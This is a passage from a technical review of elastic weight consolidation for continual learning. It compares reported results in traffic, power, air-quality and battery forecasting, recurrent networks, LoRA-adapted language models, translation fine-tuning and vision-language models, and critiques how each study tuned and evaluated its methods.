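Ordinary fine-tuning already retains the useful part of older knowledge through its starting weights. Fine-tuning on all sensors beat retraining from scratch in all nine districts and with every random seed, both across all sensors and on new ones alone. The average gains ranged from 0.32 to 0.73 vehicles. A longer training history also helped. On PEMS06, a model that Yin and colleagues had fine-tuned every year since 2005 had an MAE of 12.70 over 2018 to 2025, compared with 13.14 for one started in 2018.

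PECPM's results give EWC some indirect support. The version tested includes the EWC penalty and had the lowest error of all 13 methods on PEMS04, both across all sensors and on new ones. But PECPM also uses a different network with a pattern memory, and Yin and colleagues didn't test it without the penalty. On PEMS05, it did well on new sensors but ranked eighth across all sensors.

Yin and colleagues warn against using their tables to judge the original papers. They adapted the methods to a common protocol and fixed the settings in advance, including learning rates that differ between methods. For example, EAC ranked first in every comparison in Chen and Liang's paper, but on PEMS04 its five runs ranged from 22.4 to 28.0, and Yin and colleagues haven't established why. The rankings also change with the district, the forecast horizon and the error measure. The variation between seeds doesn't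 establish statistical significance.

Each yearly task covers only one month of data, and some published counts may include estimates that PeMS filled in for missing readings. Only 16% of the possible test targets for PEMS04 in 2002 were valid. New sensors have training data from their first year, so the scores don't measure how well a model forecasts at a sensor with no history.

The graphs connect sensors by geographic distance, not by road, and some use coordinates recorded after the date of the forecast. When Yin and colleagues reran fine-tuning on all PEMS04 sensors using only coordinates available at the time, the error rose by 2.7% overall and by 11.4% on new sensors. That test probably exaggerates the effect, because it used only four coordinate files and left many sensors without neighbours. The overall increase is about as large as the gap on PEMS04 between TrafficStream and fine-tuning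 on all sensors.

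## EWC in recurrent networks and time-series forecasting

Traffic records divide naturally into years, but many other time series have no obvious boundaries between tasks, so researchers have to choose them. Wiest trains a single model on three unrelated series in turn. Hallak and Kem (2025), in *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting*, treat each season of air-quality records as a task. He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, base the boundaries on the data. Their program collects examples that the current model handles badly and updates the model once it has 3,000 or 5,000 of them.

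A forecasting model should retain patterns that will return. Beijing's winter pollution comes back every year, and a model that has just adapted to summer may fail to predict it. But retaining a pattern that won't return makes forecasts worse. After a factory replaces its machines, for example, its old electricity demand on a cold day is no longer a useful guide. EWC doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a weight's importance depends only on the old data. The decay factor in online EWC doesn't help, since it fades both kinds of pattern at the same rate.

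### One weight at many time steps

A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far:

$$h_t = f(x_t,\, h_{t-1},\, w)$$

A recurrent network uses the same weights $w$ at every step, so the derivative with respect to each weight is the sum of that weight's effects at all the steps, and EWC squares this sum.

In a recurrent network with a single weight, $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, an input of 1 followed by $n$ zeros gives a final state of $w^n$, whose derivative with respect to $w$ is $n w^{n-1}$. If the final state is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the weight's importance (its Fisher information) is $n^2 w^{2n-2}$. With $w = 1$, the input persists in full, and the importance is 100 after 10 steps and 400 after 20. With $w = 0.5$, the input decays, and the importance is about 0.0004 after 10 steps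 and practically zero after 20. A longer sequence can therefore raise or lower a weight's importance, depending on how much of the input the network retains.

Summing the gradients over time steps before squaring is correct, unlike summing them over the examples in a batch, because a single change to the weight acts at every step.

A network with an output at every step also adds up its losses. Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the loss as

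$$-\sum_n \sum_t \log p\big(y_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, w\big)$$

and compute importance from the observed labels. In forecasting, this choice gives some days far more influence than others. Suppose a model predicts 24 hourly values, each with a sensitivity of 1 to some weight and an error of 0.1. If all 24 forecasts are too low, the gradients add up to 2.4, which gives 5.76 when squared. If half are too low and half too high, they cancel to zero. The true Fisher is 24 in both cases, assuming independent noise with variance 1. The empirical version therefore mostly protects the weights that matter on days when the whole forecast was off in one direction.

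### Longer sequences and heavier memory loads

Ehret and colleagues examined whether this reuse of weights makes EWC too rigid for recurrent networks. Their analysis of linear networks suggested that sequence length alone shouldn't matter. Unrelated tasks interfere unless the network stores their information in separate directions of the hidden state, and the more information the network has to hold for a task, the more that task constrains the recurrent weights.

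They tested this with a copying task, in which a network with 256 hidden units reads a random binary pattern and reproduces it after a stop signal. In one version, the pattern grew from 5 steps to 40. In the other, the pattern stayed at 5 steps and blank steps filled the rest of the sequence. The average importance of the recurrent weights rose quickly in the first version but not in the second. The trend was the same for Synaptic Intelligence and for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden state keeps.

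A longer pattern also requires more outputs, which adds terms to the loss, so memory may not explain the whole rise. The accuracy tests are stronger evidence. Ehret and colleagues trained networks on five tasks in a row and compared online EWC with a hypernetwork, a second network that generates a separate set of weights for each task. Training penalizes changes to the weights the hypernetwork generates for old tasks. Both methods were given the identity of each task.

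| Test | Online EWC | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a 5-step pattern in a new order | 98.66% | 99.96% |
| The same, with the input padded to 25 steps | 97.89% | 100.00% |
| Combine a pattern with 1 shuffled copy of itself | 95.45% | 99.84% |
| Combine a pattern with 5 shuffled copies | 81.80% | 93.87% |
| Classify sequences of 4 handwritten digits | 73.16% | 94.42% |

EWC's score fell by less than one percentage point when the input was five times as long. Ehret and colleagues say both methods did slightly better on longer sequences, but their figures show this only for the hypernetwork. EWC's score fell much more on tasks that required more memory and processing. In the last test, an LSTM read the pen strokes of each digit and sorted the sequences into two arbitrary groups, so guessing would score 50%. With a single digit per sequence, EWC scored above 97%. The loss function used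 only the final prediction, so extra outputs did not cause the drop.

EWC's low accuracy was partly due to difficulty learning new tasks. With five shuffled copies, its average accuracy immediately after each task was already down to 87.40%, compared with 95.73% for the hypernetwork. Forgetting then lowered EWC's average to 81.80%.

On ten tasks, each with ten everyday sounds, online EWC reached 65.6%, compared with 49.0% for fine-tuning and 77.3% for joint training. Replay with 100 stored examples per task reached 72.3%, and the hypernetwork reached 71.8%. EWC is therefore usable in recurrent networks, but these are all recognition tasks with a known task label. Forecasters working with a continuous stream usually don't have one.

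### Weather, electricity and traffic in turn

Wiest's forecasting experiment used PatchTST, a non-recurrent model that cuts a series into short patches and relates them through self-attention. He trained it from scratch on weather records, then electricity consumption, then road traffic. The table shows the final mean squared error, averaged over the three series, and forgetting, measured as the rise in error on earlier series. Standard deviations across random seeds are in brackets.

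| Method | Final error | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.2733 (0.0065) | 0.0535 (0.0081) |
| EWC | 0.2388 (0.0021) | 0.0140 (0.0020) |
| IEWC, uniform | 0.2418 (0.0038) | 0.0191 (0.0047) |
| IEWC, weighted | 0.2383 (0.0007) | 0.0147 (0.0021) |

IEWC, Wiest's version of EWC, divides out the size of each example's output gradient. Its weighted variant also gives more influence to examples whose gradients point in directions that earlier examples did not cover.

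EWC cut the final error by 13% and forgetting by about three quarters. Its lead over fine-tuning is more than five times the larger of the two standard deviations. The differences among the three penalties mean little, since weighted IEWC beat EWC by 0.0005, about a quarter of EWC's standard deviation, and EWC beat uniform IEWC by 0.0030, which is also within the variation between seeds.

Such small gaps are even less informative because Wiest chose the penalty strengths using the same error that he reports, as he did in his image comparisons. He started from five values and extended the range up to three times if the best value lay at an edge. The selected strengths were 729 for EWC and 9 for both versions of IEWC. His more careful evaluation, in which he chose settings on separate validation data, did not include forecasting.

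It is slightly surprising that IEWC brought no gain, since in a separate regression test it evened out the examples' contributions to the penalty, as it did in classification. Perhaps the imbalance does less harm in forecasting because the mean squared error also gives the worst forecasts the most weight. The comparison doesn't include replay or joint training, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better method could remove.

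### Batteries and vanishing residuals

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* tests EWC on 138 lithium-ion cells from three manufacturing batches. The model uses voltage, current and temperature data from 30 charging cycles to estimate a cell's state of health (its capacity as a fraction of the original), both now and over the next 80 cycles. Each batch is a task, and the researchers discard its data before the next one.

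The penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss when importance was computed after training had converged. The squared gradient multiplies each squared sensitivity by the squared residual, and residuals are small once training has converged. A residual of 0.01 on the health scale makes the importance 10,000 times smaller than the squared sensitivity, and this study's $\lambda$ of 0.4 cannot make up for that. The program also squared the gradient of each whole mini-batch instead of each example's gradient, which probably shrank the importances further.

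A tiny penalty can mean that $\lambda F$ is too small to hold the weights in place, or so large that they hardly move. Suppose a new task's loss is half the squared distance from a weight to 1, and the weight's anchor is 0. The penalty at the end of training is then 0.00005 both when $\lambda F$ is 0.0001 and when it is 10,000. In the battery model, the near-zero gradients make a small $\lambda F$ the much more likely explanation.

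To fix this, the researchers measured the importances at the tenth pass through each batch's data, which gave the penalty an effect without changing $\lambda$. But training continued for another 8 to 10 passes, so the weights could move away from the values at which the importances were measured. Importances measured early also favour the cells the model learns most slowly, and the right time to measure depends on how fast the model trains. Using a much larger $\lambda$, or computing importances from the sensitivities alone, would strengthen the penalty and still allow the importances to be measured at the final weights.

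After all three batches, the mean absolute error on test cells was 0.021, compared with 0.0063 for joint training. The paper concludes that EWC doesn't help when successive batches share the same distribution, because catastrophic forgetting doesn't occur. Yet the error on the first batch rose from 0.004 to 0.013 as training continued, so the model did forget. The study reports no sequential run without EWC, so readers can't tell whether the penalty reduced the forgetting.

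### Seasons that return and relationships that change

Hallak and Kem used data from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. They applied federated learning, in which each station trains on its own records and a server averages the resulting weights. They trained an LSTM to forecast the next six hours from the previous twelve, first on a full year of data and then on 11 successive seasons. The table gives the final root mean squared error on rescaled data, averaged over all the seasons and multiplied by 1,000.

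| Method | Temperature | Fine particles | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 44.94 | 81.99 | 141.75 |
| EWC, anchored to the first year | 50.74 | 75.88 | 134.32 |
| Online EWC | 44.49 | 75.63 | 133.58 |
| Replay | 42.35 | 75.31 | 132.21 |

Replay had the lowest error on all three targets, but it beat online EWC by only 0.4% on fine particles and took 21% to 26% more computing time. Because seasons recur, replay could even improve forecasts for earlier seasons.

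EWC with a fixed anchor did worse than fine-tuning on temperature, where Hallak and Kem used a $\lambda$ of 10 billion, compared with 1 million for fine particles. They had searched for settings that held forgetting below a threshold, so with a weaker penalty the model might have forgotten more but forecast better. The small gaps between methods should also be treated with caution, because the published averages don't quite match the paper's definitions. For fine particles, replay's average error just after each season was 79.19 and its forgetting was almost zero, so its final average should be near 79, but the published figure is 75.31.

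*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) warns that a penalty anchored to the first model may be insufficient when the network has to rehearse old patterns. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) concludes from earlier forecasting studies that methods like EWC mainly add stability, while replay reduces forgetting much more effectively.

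But less forgetting doesn't always mean better forecasts. He and colleagues predicted power for 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers in one region, using weather forecasts and the time of day and year. They trained their models on the first 104 days, let them update automatically over the next 570, and then tested them over 31 days. The table gives root mean squared errors averaged over the 95 cases. Forgetting is the percentage rise in error on the first 104 days.

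| Method | Error on the update period | Error on the test month | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.157 | 0.165 | – |
| Online EWC | 0.116 | 0.140 | 206% |
| Online EWC with some recent familiar examples | 0.112 | 0.135 | 208% |
| Replay of random old examples | 0.086 | 0.159 | 108% |
| Replay of generated examples | 0.046 | 0.152 | 34% |
| Training on all the data | 0.037 | 0.142 | – |

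Online EWC forgot more than either kind of replay in the table but forecast the new month better, about as well as models trained on all the data. He et al. suggest that the relationship between weather and power had drifted, and that online EWC's decay factor let the model drop outdated constraints. This is plausible, but they did not include the decay factor in their search, and the penalised models may instead have overfitted less. The errors vary widely between cases, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for each updated method.

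The same system provides a counterexample in the separate network that compresses the weather inputs before forecasting, which learns to reconstruct them. Weather statistics stayed fairly stable, and retaining earlier learning helped. In the test month, the reconstruction error was 0.021 for training on all the data, 0.053 for random replay and 0.180 for online EWC. He and colleagues chose the settings for forecasting, which may have put EWC at a disadvantage in reconstruction.

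The power test also leaves out the case where remembering should help most. The test month came about 22 months after the start, at a time of year that the first 104 days did not cover. Forgetting those days therefore did not make the model's forecasts worse, but it might have a few weeks later, when that season returned.

### Simulated blood flow

In physical simulation, old patterns don't become obsolete, because the laws of fluid flow stay the same when conditions change. In *SLE-FNO*, Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (2026) trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps one spatial field to another partly by processing their frequencies. It predicts the average frictional stress on the vessel wall from the concentration of a substance carried by the blood through an aneurysm. The first task had 200 simulations, and three later tasks, with new vessel shapes and flow rates, had ten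 each.

| Method | First task, final accuracy | Newest task | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.864 | 0.473 |
| EWC | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Replay, random selection | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.813 |
| Replay, representative selection | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.824 |
| Frozen network plus one new layer per task | 0.985 | 0.830 | 0.876 |

EWC retained much more than fine-tuning and clearly beat orthogonal gradient descent, which averaged 0.553. But EWC learned the newest task less well than any other method. Replay did better on both old and new tasks with only 18 stored simulations, about 2.3 megabytes.

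The accuracy scale understates EWC's forgetting. Elhadidy and colleagues convert the relative error $e$ into an accuracy of $\exp(-3e/5)$, so a prediction that is off by half the size of the true field still scores 0.74. EWC's relative error on the first task rose from about 2.5% to 47%, while the better replay method's rose to 29%.

Freezing the original network prevented forgetting entirely but increased the number of parameters by 1.5% to 4.4% for each new task. In this comparison, the program was given the task each input belonged to, so it could select the right layer. When it had to infer the task from the input, accuracy fell on the newest task and stayed the same on the others. Each of the three later tasks had only two test simulations per data split, so the small differences between methods on those tasks are uncertain even over ten runs.

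## EWC in language and vision-language models

People who adapt a pretrained language or vision-language model to a new language or task rarely have the data it was trained on, so they can't compute which weights matter for its existing abilities. These models are also so large that storing an importance value for every weight takes a lot of memory.

### Estimating importance on stand-in data

The usual solution to the data problem is to compute the gradients on a smaller data set that requires the abilities to be preserved. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used exam questions in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, and Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of instructions and answers in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. For models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, *RECALL* (2026) computes importance on a reference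 data set.

If an ability is missing from the stand-in data, the weights that matter only for that ability get little or no importance, and training can change them freely. The Bayesian derivation also fits less well, because it assumes that the anchor is a minimum of the old loss, but pretraining minimised a different loss from the one on the exam questions. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that their choice still needs a theoretical justification. Wiest's derivation doesn't require a minimum, but it justifies protecting only the loss on the stand-in examples.

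A language model could also generate its own sample, since it can produce text resembling its training data. Šliogeris and colleagues plan to explore this.

### Memory for a three-billion-parameter model

At two bytes per number, three billion weights take 6 GB. EWC also stores an anchor and an importance for each weight. The anchors and the importances take another 6 GB each, bringing the total to 18 GB. Importances may need four bytes, because one common two-byte format rounds numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero, so a gradient of 0.0001 would become zero when squared. With four-byte importances, the total is 24 GB.

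Zheng and colleagues cite this threefold memory requirement as a reason EWC is hard to apply to large pretrained models. The increase is smaller relative to the memory full training already uses. Gradients take another 6 GB, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages take 24 GB at four bytes per value. Training therefore needs at least 36 GB without EWC and 48 GB with it (using two-byte importances), not counting the memory for processing the examples.

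Many users avoid training all the weights by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 columns and $B$ has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 weights. Only these weights need gradients and optimiser averages.

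### Why the two factors need a joint penalty

One way to combine EWC with LoRA is to compute an importance for each entry of $A$ and $B$ and penalise changes to those entries. Zheng and colleagues prove that this generally differs from penalising the change in $W$, because it leaves out the interaction between $A$ and $B$.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, 2 and 3, so the update is their product, 6, and let $F$ be the importance of the full weight. By the chain rule, the importance of $A$ is $3^2F = 9F$ and that of $B$ is $2^2F = 4F$. Changing the factors to 3 and 2 leaves the product, and therefore the model, unchanged. Changing them to 3 and 4 doubles the product to 12. With $\lambda = 1$, separate penalties on $A$ and $B$ total $6.5F$ for either change, while a penalty on the product is zero for the first and $18F$ for the second.

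EWC-LoRA, the method of Zheng and colleagues, penalises the product:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\big[(AB)_{ij}\big]^2$$

All tasks share one adapter. After each task, the program adds the adapter's product $AB$ to the main weights, computes squared gradients for the full weight matrix on that task's data, and adds them to a running total, as in online EWC. It then deletes the data and resets $A$ to zero for the next task. The frozen main weights serve as the anchor, so the method needs no second copy of them, but it does need an importance value for every weight in the adapted layers.

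The running total of importances starts at zero unless the user supplies initial values. Starting from zero, EWC-LoRA doesn't need the missing data, but it protects only the tasks learned since pretraining and not the pretrained knowledge.

On their class-incremental CIFAR-100 test, Zheng and colleagues also compared other ways of computing importance:

| Importances | Final accuracy | Extra memory |
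|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99% | 0 GB |
| Fixed before the first task | 83.87% | 1 GB |
| Separate for $A$ and $B$ | 86.41% | 4 GB |
| Full weight matrix, updated after each task | 87.91% | 6 GB |

They suggest that the fixed importances did poorly because they include sensitivity to the frozen weights. But they prove that the gradient for the update equals the gradient for the full weight, so this can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the program measured the fixed importances before the model had learned any of the tasks. Giving every weight the same fixed importance worked almost as well, at 83.02%.

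### One shared adapter or one per task

Most other methods for continual learning with LoRA give each task its own adapter. The next table compares three of them with EWC-LoRA on four image datasets. DomainNet covers 345 classes in six visual styles, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that image models often misclassify. The memory figures are for training.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Memory |
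|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 82.99% | 69.79% | 64.87% | 40.01% | 18 GB |
| InfLoRA | 86.34% | 71.01% | 74.41% | 50.75% | 20 GB |
| SD-LoRA | 86.77% | 71.27% | 72.93% | 55.23% | 37 GB |
| CL-LoRA | 87.65% | 71.06% | 78.72% | 57.62% | – |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91% | 73.46% | 72.86% | 59.89% | 24 GB |
| Joint training | 92.82% | 76.84% | 81.69% | 65.01% | – |

EWC-LoRA was the most accurate continual method on three of the four datasets, though its lead over CL-LoRA on CIFAR-100 was within the variation between runs. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, it learned new tasks less well than InfLoRA or SD-LoRA and scored almost six points lower than CL-LoRA. Training took about as long as with plain LoRA.

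Zheng and colleagues emphasise that EWC-LoRA's storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but it is large from the start. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, EWC-LoRA stores 589,824 importances, while a rank-10 adapter has 15,360 parameters. Counting only these, separate adapters need less storage until the 39th task. With the 4,096-wide layer and rank-8 adapters described above, the two approaches need the same storage at 256 tasks. Another advantage of a shared adapter is that the program doesn't have to work out which adapter an input needs.

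The language tests used four text-classification tasks in three different orders. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.39%, compared with 75.01% for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's update at right angles to earlier ones. With the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.08%, O-LoRA 60.01% and another adapter method, TreeLoRA, 60.30%. Task order mattered more than the method, since EWC-LoRA's results with Llama ranged from 60.47% to 67.61% across the three orders. The comparison included neither plain LoRA nor joint training, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

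### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris and colleagues applied EWC to all the weights of the two-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a collection of web pages. They estimated each weight's importance from MMLU, a set of about 16,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, using the observed answers as labels. They trained the model with $\lambda$ set to 0, $10^2$, $10^3$, $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, and each run took about four hours on a cluster of eight H100 processors.

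Without the penalty, the model's accuracy on language-understanding tests fell sharply, and often ended below its starting level in Lithuanian too. With EWC, it kept its English performance on all seven tests and improved in Lithuanian on all but Belebele (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). At $\lambda = 10^{12}$, the model hardly changed.

The Lithuanian web text contains little mathematics, and training on it without EWC damaged the model's ability to solve school-level word problems. EWC preserved this ability at values of $\lambda$ above $10^6$. A separate language model, used to judge fluency, rated the Lithuanian answers as less natural once $\lambda$ reached about $10^9$. The useful range is therefore wide, but its limits are uncertain because only a few values were tested, each a thousand times the last at the upper end.

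The study used MMLU both to compute the importances and to test the result, so the other six tests are better evidence that the protection extends beyond the stand-in data. The study doesn't show that the choice of importances was responsible for the protection. It didn't test a uniform penalty, replay or a lower learning rate, and its learning rate of 0.0002 is high for training every weight of a pretrained model. Smaller steps might have prevented some of the damage without any penalty.

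### Translation: keeping general ability but losing control

Scholz and colleagues compare EWC with other methods, which the Gemma study does not do. They fine-tuned Llama models on about a million pairs of translated sentences, then checked how well the models kept their earlier abilities. They measured general performance on eight tests, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. They also tested whether the models could still follow instructions about the translation itself, such as making it formal, changing the grammatical gender of a person or keeping the text short.

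They started with a one-billion-parameter model and 11 methods. Some setting of EWC beat almost every setting of the other methods on both translation quality and general ability, for all three languages tested. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to translate between Spanish and English:

| Method | Translation quality | General ability | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
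| Before fine-tuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Unprotected fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, general examples | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, general and control examples | 87.0 | 63.3 | 35.0 |
| Mixing in general and control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| Model merging | 87.0 | 61.5 | 36.8 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |

The control examples are translations with instructions about formality or gender. Mixing is a form of replay that uses substitutes for the model's original data. Merging averages the weights of the translation model with those of a model trained on the general and control examples. Selective projection decay pulls a group of weights back towards their pretrained values only when training seems to be moving them towards a higher loss.

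With EWC, the model lost 1.7 points of general ability, compared with 11.0 under unprotected fine-tuning. In the Arabic version of the experiment, the losses were 0.7 and 8.3. The fourth and fifth rows of the table give the fairest comparison between EWC and replay, because both methods used 800 general and 1,600 control examples. EWC preserved more general ability, but replay preserved far more of the ability to follow translation instructions.

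Surprisingly, EWC failed on the translation instructions even when the importances came partly from examples of them. Scholz and colleagues suggest that the weights behind these instructions receive strong gradients throughout training, because the new task is also translation, and that the penalty can't keep them near their old values. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't measure how far individual weights drifted. The mixed model translated equally well and still followed the instructions, so the two goals don't necessarily conflict.

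With mixing, the instruction score fell from 67.0 to 33.7, about the level of unprotected fine-tuning, when the control examples were worded differently from the test. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular prompts. Neither method preserved a general ability to follow instructions about translation.

### TRACE: a gain that didn't recur

Wiest tested EWC on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, using rank-8 LoRA adapters. The model learned three tasks from the TRACE benchmark in turn: identifying the stance of Chinese texts, classifying statements about monetary policy and answering science questions.

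| Method | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.5760 | 0.1139 |
| EWC | 0.5972 | 0.0762 |
| EWC-DR | 0.5972 | 0.0781 |
| IEWC, uniform | 0.5938 | 0.0820 |
| IEWC, weighted | 0.6272 | 0.0046 |

Weighted IEWC seems to solve the problem almost completely, but Wiest chose the settings using the same scores he reports. The selected penalty strength was 59,049 for weighted IEWC, 0.111 for uniform IEWC and 1 for EWC. The weighting keeps the average weight of the examples at one, so it can't account for most of the 500,000-fold difference between the two versions of IEWC. The gain may have come from a search that happened to reach a much stronger penalty.

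The lead disappeared in the held-out test, where Wiest chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data and trained on three tasks in all six possible orders. He replaced the monetary-policy task because its validation and test files were identical. Sequential fine-tuning scored 0.5697, EWC 0.5703, uniform IEWC 0.5692 and weighted IEWC 0.5646. The difference between EWC and uniform IEWC was 0.0011, with a 95% interval that extends more than 0.01 in both directions.

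Joint training scored 0.6391, so there was still some forgetting to prevent, but EWC prevented almost none of it. Wiest's penalty assigns an importance to each trainable parameter, so with LoRA it weights the entries of $A$ and $B$ separately. Ignoring the interaction between $A$ and $B$ may have weakened EWC here, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of penalty more than doubled accuracy on ImageNet-R.

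*From Weights to Features* (2026) found a much larger benefit on another version of TRACE, where EWC and Synaptic Intelligence each cut forgetting by about two thirds. The paper's own method, which penalises changes in the model's internal features instead of its weights, had a retention score of 0.932 against EWC's 0.896 and learned new tasks equally well.

### Questions about images

Liu and Chang tested EWC and EWC-DR on ViLT, a pretrained model that processes images and text together. They trained it on four tasks in sequence: answering questions about images (VQAv2), judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true (NLVR2), deciding whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), and answering questions that require common sense about a scene (VCR).

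They measure forgetting as the share of a task's original improvement that later training destroys:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy just after learning} - \text{final accuracy}}{\text{accuracy just after learning} - \text{accuracy just before learning}}$$

On NLVR2, where guessing should give 50% accuracy, accuracy with EWC fell from 72.85% to 52.13%, a forgetting of 90.66%. With EWC-DR, it fell from 72.77% to 66.51%, a forgetting of 27.48%.

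| Task | EWC, final accuracy | EWC-DR, final accuracy | EWC, forgetting | EWC-DR, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 18.70% | 33.61% | 72.46% | 50.37% |
| NLVR2 | 52.13% | 66.51% | 90.66% | 27.48% |
| SNLI-VE | 41.84% | 50.86% | 79.39% | 57.52% |
| VCR | 59.30% | 59.38% | – | – |

EWC-DR retained earlier tasks better than plain EWC while learning each new task about equally well. This suggests that plain EWC could have used a stronger penalty. Liu and Chang took their training settings from an earlier benchmark and don't describe tuning $\lambda$ for EWC, either here or in their class-incremental tests.

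EWC-DR has not shown the same advantage over EWC in language models. The two methods tied in Wiest's first TRACE test, where he tuned each separately. In the smaller translation model, the EWC-DR setting that Scholz and colleagues selected for Amharic gave a general score of 38.6, the same as unprotected fine-tuning, while EWC reached 42.4.

### How EWC ranks in other recent comparisons

Replay did better than EWC when a language model had to retain a series of specific tasks whose examples were available. In *FOREVER* (2026), EWC's overall scores in three settings were 51.0%, 44.8% and 32.9%, compared with 65.1%, 64.5% and 34.7% for replay at fixed intervals. Forgetting was also greater with EWC in all three. EWC did better in the translation result for general ability, where a small set of stand-in examples had to represent everything the model knew.

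LoRA can forget less than EWC because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained smaller text models on four tasks. LoRA forgot only 1.7% but reached a final accuracy of 59.3%, while full fine-tuning forgot 24.2% and reached 64.8%. In separate runs, the best EWC setting forgot 15.5% and reached 67.0%. The ranking is tentative because the runs used different random seeds. Raising $\lambda$ from 100 to 5,000 reduced EWC's forgetting by less than one percentage point, though a still stronger penalty might have helped.

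EWC can also lead to more forgetting than no protection. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model to reconstruct brain scans, first from mostly healthy people and later from patients with several kinds of disease. They measured quality in decibels, where a fall of 10 means the mean squared error has grown tenfold. Peak forgetting was 10.20 decibels with EWC and 5.93 without it. Freezing the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier scans reduced peak forgetting to 0.03 decibels.

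EWC scored slightly higher than unprotected training (0.835 against 0.829) on structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images. The training loss was also based on structural similarity. If the importances came from that loss, the penalty protected the patterns in the scans but let the model change their brightness, which would explain why the two measures rank the two methods differently.
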